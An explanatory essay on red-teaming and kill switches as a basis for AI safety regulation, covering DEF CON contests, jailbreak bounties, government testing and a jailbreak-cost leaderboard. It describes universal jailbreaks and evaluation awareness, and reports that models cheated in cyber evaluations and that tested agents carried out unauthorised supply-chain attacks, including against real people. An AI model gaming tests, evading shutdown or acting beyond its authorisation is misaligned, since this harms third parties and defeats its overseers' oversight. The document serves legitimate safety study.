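# Red-teaming and kill switches as a basis for global AI safety regulation

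## Red-teaming, kill switches and the case for requiring them

Red-teaming is structured testing in which people or programs attack an AI system to find its faults. A kill switch is any mechanism that halts a running AI system or cuts off access to it in an emergency. Both recur in proposals to regulate advanced AI, often together, since each seems to make up for a weakness in the other. Testing may catch a danger before it reaches the public, and the kill switch is meant for dangers the testers missed.

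Most of these proposals concern frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines them as models whose performance is no more than a year behind the best.

### From war games to chatbots

The "red" in red-teaming comes from Kriegsspiel, a table-top game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy, as Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) recount in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red meant the Soviet Union, and *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) dates the US military's formal use of the term to the 1960s at the latest. After the attacks of September 2001 the Pentagon set up standing red teams to challenge planners' assumptions.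 In this older sense, a red team tests plans and beliefs as well as machines. Majumdar and colleagues complain that AI companies have dropped most of this broader role and test models that already exist, when a red team could have asked at the outset whether to build them.

Computer security took up the practice early. For more than a decade from about 1970, groups of computer scientists working for the US government tried to break into sensitive computers, and according to an account quoted by The CyberWire, they succeeded every time. This tradition includes ethical hackers, who attack systems with permission or in good faith in order to report weaknesses, and bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders who report them.

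Security testers usually find flaws that the owner can fix, but this is much less certain with AI. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that a small code change often fixes an ordinary software flaw, whereas many of the best-known flaws in AI systems have no known fix. For over a decade, researchers have studied images altered to fool image-recognition models, and they have made little progress in defending against them.

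*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) suggested that AI should have red teams. OpenAI has brought in outside testers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). The practice spread through the industry within about a year of ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

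### Who attacks AI systems, and what they look for

Much red-teaming consists of attacks on safeguards, the measures meant to keep a model from giving harmful help. These include refusal training, which teaches the model to decline certain requests, and classifiers, separate models that screen requests or answers and block those they flag as dangerous. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A universal jailbreak works across a class of forbidden requests, so finding one can undo the protection for all of them. Red-teamers also look for behaviour that nobody asked for. OpenAI's testers found that its voice model GPT-4o sometimes imitated the user's voice when answering.

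The attackers come from inside and outside the companies. Company staff know the system best, but Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues note in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (2024) that employees may be unable to refuse the work or speak publicly about what they find. Companies also hire contractors. Anthropic once enlisted several hundred untrained crowdworkers and told them to "make the AI behave badly". For GPT-4, OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts, mostly from cybersecurity and the policing of online platforms. Ethical hackers and volunteers take part through public events and bug bounties.

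Governments now do some of this work themselves. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models before their public release. Brundage and colleagues report that the two institutes found safety problems that developers dealt with before release.

In automated red-teaming, another model writes the attacks, and a classifier often grades the answers. Ahmad and colleagues also describe a mixed method, in which people write a first batch of attacks and a model generates more from it.

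A red team's findings depend heavily on which version of the system it tests. An early version without safeguards shows what the model can do, but nobody outside the company will ever use that version. The finished product is the version people will use, but by the time the red team tests it, the public has it too. Testers of more autonomous systems work in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to contain a system under test. A further difficulty is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably in a test. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, good behaviour in the sandbox is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

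### Benchmarks and audits

People often confuse red-teaming with benchmarking and auditing. If a company claims its model will not help anyone make a biological weapon, a benchmark would measure how often the model refuses a fixed list of requests for such help. Red-teamers would try to get the help anyway, changing their approach each time the model refused. An auditor would ask whether the company ran the tests it claims to have run, what it did about the results, and whether anyone could have overruled the safety staff.

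Benchmarks ask every model the same questions, so the scores are comparable and cheap to produce. NIST, the US standards institute, recommends automated benchmarks to organisations short of time or expertise, but concedes in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that they cannot meet every objective. Ahmad and colleagues argue that red-teaming is most useful where nobody yet knows what a good benchmark would measure, and that its findings can later become benchmark questions. Red-teaming results are harder to compare, because two teams with different skills, hours and access will find different faults. Majumdar and colleagues also find no consensus in the field on scope, structure or criteria. A law that requires only "red-teaming" therefore leaves open how much must be done, by whom and against what.

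An audit is broader than red-teaming and needs a standard to measure against. Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep access to non-public information. It covers the whole company, including its computer security and its internal use of unreleased models. A red-team report can serve as evidence in an audit but cannot replace one.

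### What a kill switch can mean

The phrase suggests a red button. In policy debate it covers at least five different acts.

An operator can stop inference, the running of a trained model to produce outputs, which makes the model unavailable to everyone. It can also cut off only a single user or group of users. Milder versions of both include slowing the model down, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. These measures are kill switches in the strict sense, because they act on a system in use.

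Withdrawal means taking a model or service off the market, as distinct from halting a running system. In practice the two can overlap. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the effect a global kill switch.

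A developer can also act earlier, by halting training before a more capable model exists or by declining to release a finished one. Leading companies pledged at Seoul in 2024 not to release a model if they could not keep severe risks within limits. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) separates these decisions about the pace of development from the problem of stopping a system already in operation. This distinction is useful because a company may be very good at one and unprepared for the other.

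How much a kill switch can stop depends on where the model runs. Suppose a wholesaler uses AI to process its suppliers' bills, and the model starts to approve forged invoices. In the simplest arrangement, the staff upload invoices to the developer's website and pay whatever the model approves. The model is hosted, which means that its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) stay on the developer's servers. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, but here only the developer has one. The developer can therefore end the approvals by closing the service to this customer or to all customers.

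Suppose the wholesaler now gives the whole job to an agent, an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, with little supervision. The program that drives the agent runs on a server rented from a cloud company and has a login to the wholesaler's bank. The model still produces only text and, as Perez stresses, the program turns that text into action, in this case a payment. The model's developer can refuse to serve the program's requests, but it cannot recall payments the agent has already scheduled, and the wholesaler may have configured the program to switch to another company's model when the first one stops responding. The wholesaler can cancel the login, the bank can freeze the account, and the cloud company can turn off the server. Each controls only part of the shutdown, so someone has to know what all the parts are.

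Finally, suppose the wholesaler runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on a computer in its back office. The developer has no kill switch for that copy and may not know the wholesaler exists. The wholesaler can shut down its own copy but not anyone else's. If a red team later finds a dangerous fault, the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

### From practice to proposed law

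Red-teaming entered American policy on 30 October 2023, when President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023). The order defined AI red-teaming as a "structured testing effort" to find flaws and weak points in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and with the developer's help. These flaws could be harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour, or potential for misuse. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy observed that this definition is broader than the usual one in computer security, because the testing need not involve an attack. Developers of models that posed a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health had to share their red-team results with the government. The order covered models that could help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction and models that could evade human control through deception, but it did not give anyone the power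 to shut a model down.

President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but its definition of red-teaming remained in use. Majumdar and colleagues give nearly the same wording as the field's working definition. Gillespie and colleagues expected red-teaming to return in later attempts at regulation.

Other governments had moved in the same direction. Andrew Eichen, in a survey for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists the G7's call for independent external testing, the EU's requirement of adversarial testing for the riskiest general-purpose models, and voluntary codes in Britain and Canada. He explains that red-teaming appeals to regulators because they can set a numerical standard for a system that sorts loan applications but can't easily set one for a model that writes anything on any subject. Instead, they name the outcomes they fear and leave testers to look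 for them.

Shutdown requirements have less precedent. The EU's AI Act includes a "stop" button for high-risk systems. California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. Interest revived in 2026 as models got better at hacking. Asked in April whether AI needed safeguards or a kill switch, Trump said "there should be", according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI's President and CEO on Trump's support for an AI 'kill switch'* (2026). In July members of Congress introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), whose definition of red-teaming closely follows the one in the 2023 order. In a statement published by Rep. Lieu's office, one supporter argued that no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down.

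### The argument, premise by premise

Together, these proposals rest on an argument that their supporters seldom state explicitly. It starts with a fault in a model, ends with a halt that works anywhere in the world, and needs five premises. If one of them is false, the tools may still be worth having, but regulators can promise less from a rule based on them. Ten cases bear on the premises, including a hacking convention, a withdrawal under government order, a break-in by AI agents and the rules that already apply to financial firms.

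1. **Testing finds the faults that matter.** A red team can prove that a fault exists. It cannot prove that none is left. The premise therefore needs something more than a long list of findings: the faults that testers find in the time they have must include the ones that would do the most harm, and the model must behave in the test roughly as it will in use.

2. **A bad result forces a decision.** Someone must repair the fault, delay the release or call it off. Without a process for acting on findings, Majumdar and colleagues write, red-teaming is merely performative. Where a fault has no known cure, the choice may be between releasing a model with a known weakness and not releasing it, and the company that makes this choice also bears the cost of delay. Brundage and colleagues call that a structural conflict of interest.

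3. **A stop reaches everything that is running.** This covers the agent on a rented server and the copy in the back office as well as the developer's own machines. It also assumes that the system does not defeat the stop. A train resists its brakes only through momentum, Perez notes, but a sufficiently capable agent can act against the mechanism meant to halt it. At the far end lies loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down an AI system.

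4. **Someone has the authority and the evidence to order it.** A working button is not enough. In February 2026 a man fell at the foot of an escalator at a station near Boston and his clothing caught in the steps. For more than twenty minutes riders passed him and nobody pressed the marked stop button, though any of them could have. He died ten days later. Perez uses the case to argue that stopping is an institutional practice, which depends on who may act, on what evidence, and whose knowledge counts. With AI the danger is harder to see than a trapped man, and a mistaken stop can do damage of its own, as it can in a chemical plant, where an abrupt halt may cause the very release it was meant to prevent.

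5. **The duty binds developers in every relevant country.** Those are at least the countries where companies build frontier models, and probably also the ones that host the computers. Brundage and colleagues make the economic point about audits, and it carries over: if only some developers take part, the careful ones bear the costs and the public remains exposed to the weakest. With open-weight models the difficulty is physical as well, since a file published in one country can be running in all the others the same day.

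## Ethical hackers: DEF CON and bug bounties

Public testing makes it easiest to check whether testers find important faults and whether anyone then repairs them. The best-known public test took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, an annual hacker convention in Las Vegas, where 2,244 people spent two and a half days attacking language models.

### DEF CON 2023

AI Village, which runs AI events at the convention, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence organised the event. The White House supported them, and its science office called the event the first of its kind (Mislove, 2023, *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*). The models came from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*.

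The newsletter item *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* reported that contestants had 50 minutes for 21 tasks. They tried to make a model reveal a hidden credit card number, get a sum wrong, invent a mountain range, defame a real person or misstate a citizen's rights. Contestants who thought a conversation had succeeded could submit it for grading. In *Generative Red Team Challenge*, the organisers reported 17,469 conversations and 6,384 submissions, of which the graders accepted 2,702. The top three scorers each won a graphics card worth $4,500.

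Contestants held 2,350 conversations about the credit card number and only 275 about citizens' rights, although false advice on voting or taxes could do real harm. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* describes this as typical of crowds with little time. They choose tasks where they can succeed quickly, so the harder risks may remain untested, and a long list of the faults they find is weak evidence about the worst ones.

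The organisers later released the conversations and a report, whose summary appears in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). According to the report, the approaches that worked best looked much like ordinary conversation, so even a user who isn't trying to attack the model may get agreement instead of a correction when they confidently state a mistaken belief.

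It is much harder to establish what the companies repaired, because neither the figures nor the summary lists any fixes. The published conversations do not name the company behind each answer. Some companies also supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied systems with extra layers of protection. An outsider therefore cannot look up one company's faults and check a year later whether they are gone.

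### Flaw reports in 2024

The next year's event was smaller and stricter. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger et al., 2024) describes how 495 hackers attacked a single model, OLMo, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. This time the hackers had to file flaw reports, arguing with evidence that OLMo broke a claim in its model card, the published document in which its makers set out what the model is for and how well it performs.

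Judges from the institute and its safety-testing partner, UL Research Institutes, assessed whether each reported flaw was important, was supported by the evidence and contradicted the model card. The software logged every prompt and answer, so nobody could show the judges five failures by the model and hide fifty attempts that had found none.

The judges sent most reports back at the first stage, usually because the hacker had shown only one bad answer. A language model's answers vary between attempts, so a single failure does not show how often the model fails. To keep people interested, the judges began paying $50 for a striking single example and $500 for proof of a systematic fault. Hackers then submitted many single jailbreaks, and at the end of the first day the judges stopped paying $50 for them. One security engineer was frustrated when the judges would not accept single failures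 as proof, and again when they stopped paying for his jailbreaks, but he changed his approach and earned $2,350. In total, the hackers filed 200 reports and earned $7,400 of a possible $10,000.

The results of this event can be traced. One participant showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong, although the model card could be read as endorsing that use. The institute amended the card to rule out legal advice. While reviewing the reports, the judges also found that the event's set-up applied OLMo's safety filter more permissively than they had expected, which made jailbreaks easier. Tests of the model alone would have missed this, because the fault lay in how the model and filter were connected.

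However, amending the card did not change the model, which could still give legal advice to anyone who asked. McGregor and colleagues expect responsible users to heed the warning. That is a reasonable hope for legal advice, but a warning does not stop someone who wants help with a weapon.

### Paying for universal jailbreaks

AI companies' bug bounties for dangerous misuse are narrower than either DEF CON event. In most of them, participants try to find a universal jailbreak that gets a model to help with biological or chemical weapons.

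Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the fullest public account of a jailbreak bug bounty. The company guarded its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet with classifiers and offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that drew detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded. But the classifiers blocked too many harmless requests and were expensive to run.

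Anthropic built a more practical version and tested it on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts. The classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. In February 2025 Anthropic opened the new system to the public for a week, with eight questions, and 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on the test. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, so a five-day test would have given Anthropic a second clean result. Four entrants got through all eight on the sixth and seventh days, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

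Anthropic points out that the demonstration favoured the attackers. An automatic grader told them at once whether an answer counted, and the company left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal service, it could investigate suspicious users and fix weaknesses. This is fair, though a criminal group could take longer than a week and would not report its success.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that in more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no attack got a successor system to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that an external bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. The bounty's roughly 100,000 attempts yielded two jailbreaks that worked only on particular tasks, according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*. However, British government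 testers had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief trial, and a reported jailbreak led to the model's temporary withdrawal the same month.

OpenAI has published much less about the results of its bounties. It opened one for its ChatGPT agent in July 2025, and its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for one prompt that got the model to answer ten questions. OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) made the programme permanent and private and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Anthropic's maximum rose to $35,000, according to its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026). Higher rewards could mean that breaks have become harder to find, but OpenAI's announcements don't give the numbers of entrants, hours or breaks needed to check this.

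OpenAI says of its GPT-5.6 models that it reproduces each reported jailbreak, acts against it and tests again. Outsiders have to take this largely on trust. Anthropic's rules forbid participants to reveal a jailbreak without the company's consent, even after the company has fixed it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) put every prompt, answer, finding and message under a non-disclosure agreement. There is good reason to keep a working jailbreak for weapons questions secret, but not the number of jailbreaks or the days each repair took. Anthropic's 2025 account shows that a company can publish the number of entrants, hours and jailbreaks without giving anyone instructions for a jailbreak.

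### What a clean result proves

Suppose a tester draws 3,000 requests at random from all those a model will receive, and the safeguards hold every time. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. For a failure rate of 0.1% this comes to about 5%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 0.1%. (A handy approximation is three divided by the number of trials.)

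Once the model is in wide use, a failure rate of 0.1% would still produce 10,000 failures in every ten million requests. To bring the upper limit on the failure rate down to one in ten million, the tester would need about 30 million trials without a failure.

Even this limit does not hold against attackers, because they drop methods that fail and repeat those that work instead of choosing requests at random. Participants in Anthropic's demonstration had more than 300,000 exchanges with the system, but the average result hardly matters once one entrant has a method that works on all eight questions. The 3,000 hours of the earlier bounty also cannot be treated as 3,000 random trials or added up to give a failure rate, because an hour may contain dozens of related attempts by someone who learns from each.

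A bounty that turns up nothing is better read as evidence of how difficult an attack is, since people with a certain level of skill, access and reward did not find a way through in a certain time. Anthropic's stated aim for Fable 5 fits this. The company thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak, and wants to make the remaining ones slow and expensive enough to catch before anyone uses them at scale. This depends on monitoring how people use the model, which a developer can't do when an open-weight model runs on someone else's computer.

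### Why the rates rarely compare

Comparing how often two models fail might not let a regulator avoid these problems. Such comparisons usually use the attack success rate, the share of attacks that get the forbidden result. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that these comparisons often lack a sound basis.

Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing red-teaming results to comparing results from medical trials. If 65% of patients on a new drug are alive after two years, and 40% of patients on the old one are alive after three, the figures don't show that the new drug is better, because they cover different periods. Success rates from red-teaming can be just as hard to compare, because two teams may define success differently, start from different harmful requests or give their attackers different resources. The researchers therefore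 set two conditions for a valid comparison. The two tests must try to measure comparable quantities, and each must measure its own quantity accurately. The second condition can fail if, for example, the person or program judging the answers makes systematic mistakes.

How a team counts attempts can greatly change the result. If an attack works 1% of the time and each try is independent, an attacker who makes 100 tries has a 63% chance of at least one success. One team could report 1% and another 63% for the same attack on the same model.

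The success rate at DEF CON 2023 depends on whether it is calculated from submissions or conversations. Graders accepted 42% of submissions (the organisers reported 45%, which does not match their own counts), but only 15% of all conversations ended in an accepted submission. Neither figure measures how often any model fails, because contestants chose their own tasks and submitted only what they believed had worked.

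Protection can also vary by language. In one comparison from a public exercise in Singapore, testers took 1.09 hours to succeed in English and no time at all in Khmer, according to IMDA's *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026). A test only in English would have missed the weaker protection in Khmer, which matters for any rule meant to apply across borders.

Some comparisons are still valid. Anthropic's reported drop in attack success rate from 86% to 4.4% comes from the same kinds of attack on the same model with and without classifiers, so it is decent evidence that the classifiers stopped those attacks. The 4.4% can't be compared with the 5.4% that SC Media reports for an automated attacker against Fable 5, because the tasks and the attacker were different.

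Even a single jailbreak can be hard to classify. Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek that when a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic replied that some of the answers had not come from that model and that the others contained only public information. Anthropic alone also decides what counts as a jailbreak in its bug bounty.

After the withdrawal, Anthropic proposed a five-level severity scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking. The score depends on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack and how easily others can find it. The same output can score differently over time. A jailbreak that found the software flaw Log4Shell would have been serious in December 2021, when nobody else could find it, and would score zero now that every scanner detects it. Anthropic calls the scale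 an early draft. A shared scale would help governments and companies discuss the same jailbreak consistently, but it would not measure how likely the next one is.

### The charge of security theatre

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* argues that treating red-teaming as a cure for every AI risk comes close to "security theater", which reassures people without making them much safer. Its evidence includes six exercises, among them DEF CON 2023 and tests of GPT-4 and Bing Chat. Testers found problems in all six, but the findings never led to a decision to withhold the model. Only half the exercises produced public examples of the harmful behaviour. None came with a full account of its cost, and it was often hard to tell whether the developers had sufficiently addressed the risks. One reason the models were still released, the paper suggests, is that a company's own testers may be reluctant to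 recommend stopping a release, and outsiders usually lack the power to stop one.

The charge is narrower than the phrase suggests. In all six cases red-teamers found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods had missed, and the paper recommends continuing red-teaming alongside other tests. A release also doesn't prove that the company ignored its testers. Ahmad and colleagues report that outsiders found a way past DALL-E's protections against sexual images, and that OpenAI strengthened those protections before release. Once a repair works, releasing the model may be the right decision, but the public can seldom tell whether a company repaired a fault or ignored it.

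One answer is to fix the scope beforehand. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* lists questions for this: which version the team will test, for which risk, with what resources, and how much risk is acceptable. The last is the most useful to a regulator, because a company that has stated its limit in advance will find it harder to explain away a bad result. Some financial regulators already go further and require banks to undergo hacking tests.

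Developers could also publish more about the testing. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that they could disclose what the testers examined and when, who the testers were, and examples that affected a decision. The question list also covers who must make each repair and how anyone will check it. With that information, an outsider could follow a fault from discovery to repair, as was possible with OLMo's model card.

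McGregor and colleagues favour a coordinated, industry-wide system for disclosing flaws, with reports in a public database like the one the United States keeps for software vulnerabilities. They leave open what to disclose and how soon. Publishing a flaw early warns users and the firms that build on the model, but it can also show attackers how to exploit the flaw before the developer has fixed it. If a flaw has no known fix, waiting for one could mean never publishing.

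### Legal protection for outside testers

Red-teaming and bug bounties don't work if testers are afraid to report what they find. McGregor and colleagues note that computer security took decades to develop a culture that protects hackers from prison when they disclose weaknesses. They found no comparable culture for reporting AI flaws, and argue that this lack of protection has held back evaluations the public needs.

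In the United States the main worry is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. In 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to bring charges under it for good-faith security research. That policy does not stop a company from suing a tester or closing the tester's account. It also concerns security flaws, so it may not cover someone who shows that a chatbot gives false legal advice.

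In 2026, testers of the leading companies' models get the clearest permission by joining a bounty programme. Anthropic and OpenAI both select applicants, and Anthropic gives those it accepts free access to a version of its model for authorised red-teaming. In return, accepted testers sign non-disclosure agreements. Testers outside these programmes can publish freely but do not get this permission.

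McGregor and colleagues call for a safe harbour, which would legally protect independent testing even where the company has no programme of its own. Longpre and colleagues had proposed one earlier in 2024, under which AI companies would promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. It is hard to tell who is acting in good faith, since a tester's question about a pathogen can look exactly like a terrorist's. Rules requiring testers to report privately to the developer first would help to tell them apart. A company's promise would still cover only its own models, and a national law would protect testers only in that country, even though the servers they attack may be in another.

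## Government testing in Britain and the United States

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, test models by agreement with the companies that make them. Their testers therefore don't have to worry about lawsuits or closed accounts, and they can attack versions of a model that bounty hunters never see. But neither agency can make a company provide a model or fix a fault.

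### Who gets tested, and who sees the results

AISI began testing models in November 2023 and had studied more than 30 by December 2025, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute asks models questions about biology and chemistry, and has them write laboratory instructions and attack simulated computer networks. Its experts also pose as attackers and try to jailbreak the models' safeguards. Other tests concern loss of control, for example whether a model has the skills to copy itself onto other computers. Some studies involve non-experts. In one, those who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing workable instructions for a virus experiment, compared with those who had only the internet.

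Testers learn little about a model's knowledge of a pathogen if it refuses to discuss the subject, so developers often give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards or none, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026). Specialists from other agencies can take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

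That month CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed similar agreements in August 2024, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that these continued in updated form. Many had expected the Trump administration to shift the centre's focus from safety to speeding up AI. The centre's previous director had reportedly lasted four days. Because the testing programme rests on agreements, officials can expand it quickly but could also shrink it just as quickly.

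The two governments sometimes test models together. They tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, which they found less capable at hacking than the leading closed American models, according to AISI. CAISI has also evaluated models from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. Governments can study a foreign model this way once it is public, but by then it is too late to ask the developer to delay its release.

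The developer and the government see far more of the results than the public does. AISI has published separate evaluations of some models, including Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, but its trends report doesn't name the models in its safeguard comparisons or give the details of the most dangerous tasks. NIST gives the number of CAISI's evaluations but not how many found a serious fault or how many led to a repair. It says only that the agreements support "voluntary product improvements". An outsider can't follow a fault from discovery to repair, as was also the case with the hackers' findings at DEF CON in 2023.

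### A universal jailbreak for every system

By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had tested. The answers it got with these jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those from a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

Breaking the models had come to take more work, though. AISI compared two leading models released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the first in only 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack.

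This is good evidence that a company can make its model much harder to break, but weaker evidence about the industry, because it compares two models on one subject. In its announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the government described the change as happening "between model generations", but AISI does not say in its report that the same company made both models.

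Biology is also among the subjects that companies defend best. In a December 2025 presentation, AISI's Xander Davies reported that getting past a model's safeguards took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) also reports that open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

Safeguards do not seem to improve simply because models become more capable. AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science test with how well they resisted attackers in a public competition, and found almost no relationship (R² = 0.097, meaning test scores accounted for about a tenth of the variation in resistance). The institute attributes most of the difference between models to how much work companies put into their defences. This is encouraging for regulators, because they can require companies to do that work.

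AISI's findings from 2026 are less encouraging. In February the institute described an automated method for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so the hours experts need to jailbreak a model may no longer be a good measure of its safety. In July it reported that leading open-weight models trailed the closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. If a pre-release test leads a company to restrict a dangerous skill in a closed model, people may be able to download a model with the same skill about half a year later.

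Test results also depend on how much computing power the testers allow. AISI found that raising the usual limits changed which tasks agents could complete, so a test with a low limit can make a model look less dangerous than it is. Models also cheated in all of the institute's cyber capability evaluations.

In September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks tamper with software or services that the target relies on. The simulations do not measure how often the model would carry out such attacks in ordinary use.

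Testing can itself be dangerous. During a routine evaluation in 2026, agents that AISI was testing took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute disclosed the incident, changed its security and published an inquiry into why the model, Claude Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack. Any law requiring more pre-deployment testing of such models would also need to set safety rules for the testers.

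### What it costs to break four leading models

AISI reported that basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, but it did not name the systems. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a Californian non-profit, tested the leading models of four American companies with the same set of attacks and compared them by name. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the design of the test.

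The team collected known jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and wrote software to combine them. The software assembled 1,000 attacks at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. The forbidden requests covered five subjects: chemical threats, biological threats, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives, and hacking. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the team tried each attack on eight requests per subject and dropped those that worked on fewer than half. It tested the remaining attacks on a second sample of 24 requests, and those that passed on the full set of 72. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in a subject.

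| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

The cost of breaking a model therefore varies more than a hundredfold. For hacking alone, the cost for Grok fell to $24, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). These figures apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for ranking models than for predicting what a criminal would spend. The $14,000 is a statistical minimum, because the tests found no way to break the model and the average cost of finding one therefore cannot be calculated.

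The comparison avoids most of the problems that Chouldechova and colleagues identified, because all four models faced the same attacks and requests, and the same automatic graders judged the answers. Settings differed slightly. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran with less reasoning in the first round, but this should have made them easier to break. The graders agreed with human judges on 89% of 600 sample answers. They missed about 24% of the successes and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes, so the true number of jailbreaks is probably higher.

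The two zeros do not rule out successful attacks. The software picked its attacks at random, so dividing three by the number of attempts gives a likely upper limit on the share of attacks that work. With no successes in 1,000 attempts, that limit is 0.3%. The techniques could be combined in more than 100 million ways, so if the sample was representative, as many as 300,000 combinations could still work.

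Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to a model's answers, which require more resources but can be particularly effective against strong safeguards. AISI's experts can change their approach as they test. This difference helps explain why AISI broke every system it tested while FAR.AI did not break two of the four it tested.

A newer model was not always safer. Ten of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, and none of them worked on Grok 4.5. In the other four subjects, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

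Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, objected that the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety, because jailbreaks differ in severity and the company has several layers of protection. The objection has some merit. Timm and colleagues checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct or would help an attacker. They also did not test whether Google would have noticed the customer and closed the account. But the objection does not explain why the same attacks failed against two competitors, whose defences are publicly documented. An attacker needs only one capable model that will help, so Anthropic's strong safeguards do little to protect the public if Google's or xAI's are weak.

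FAR.AI turned its test into a minimum standard that governments could use when buying AI or agreeing on international expectations. It does not treat a pass as proof of safety. A failure is more informative, because it means that a model is vulnerable to known attacks that other companies have already found ways to stop. FAR.AI gave the companies a full version of its findings before publication, but no federal law required them to fix the problems.

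Researchers with fewer connections may struggle even to deliver such a warning. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them.

### The executive order and the White House accord

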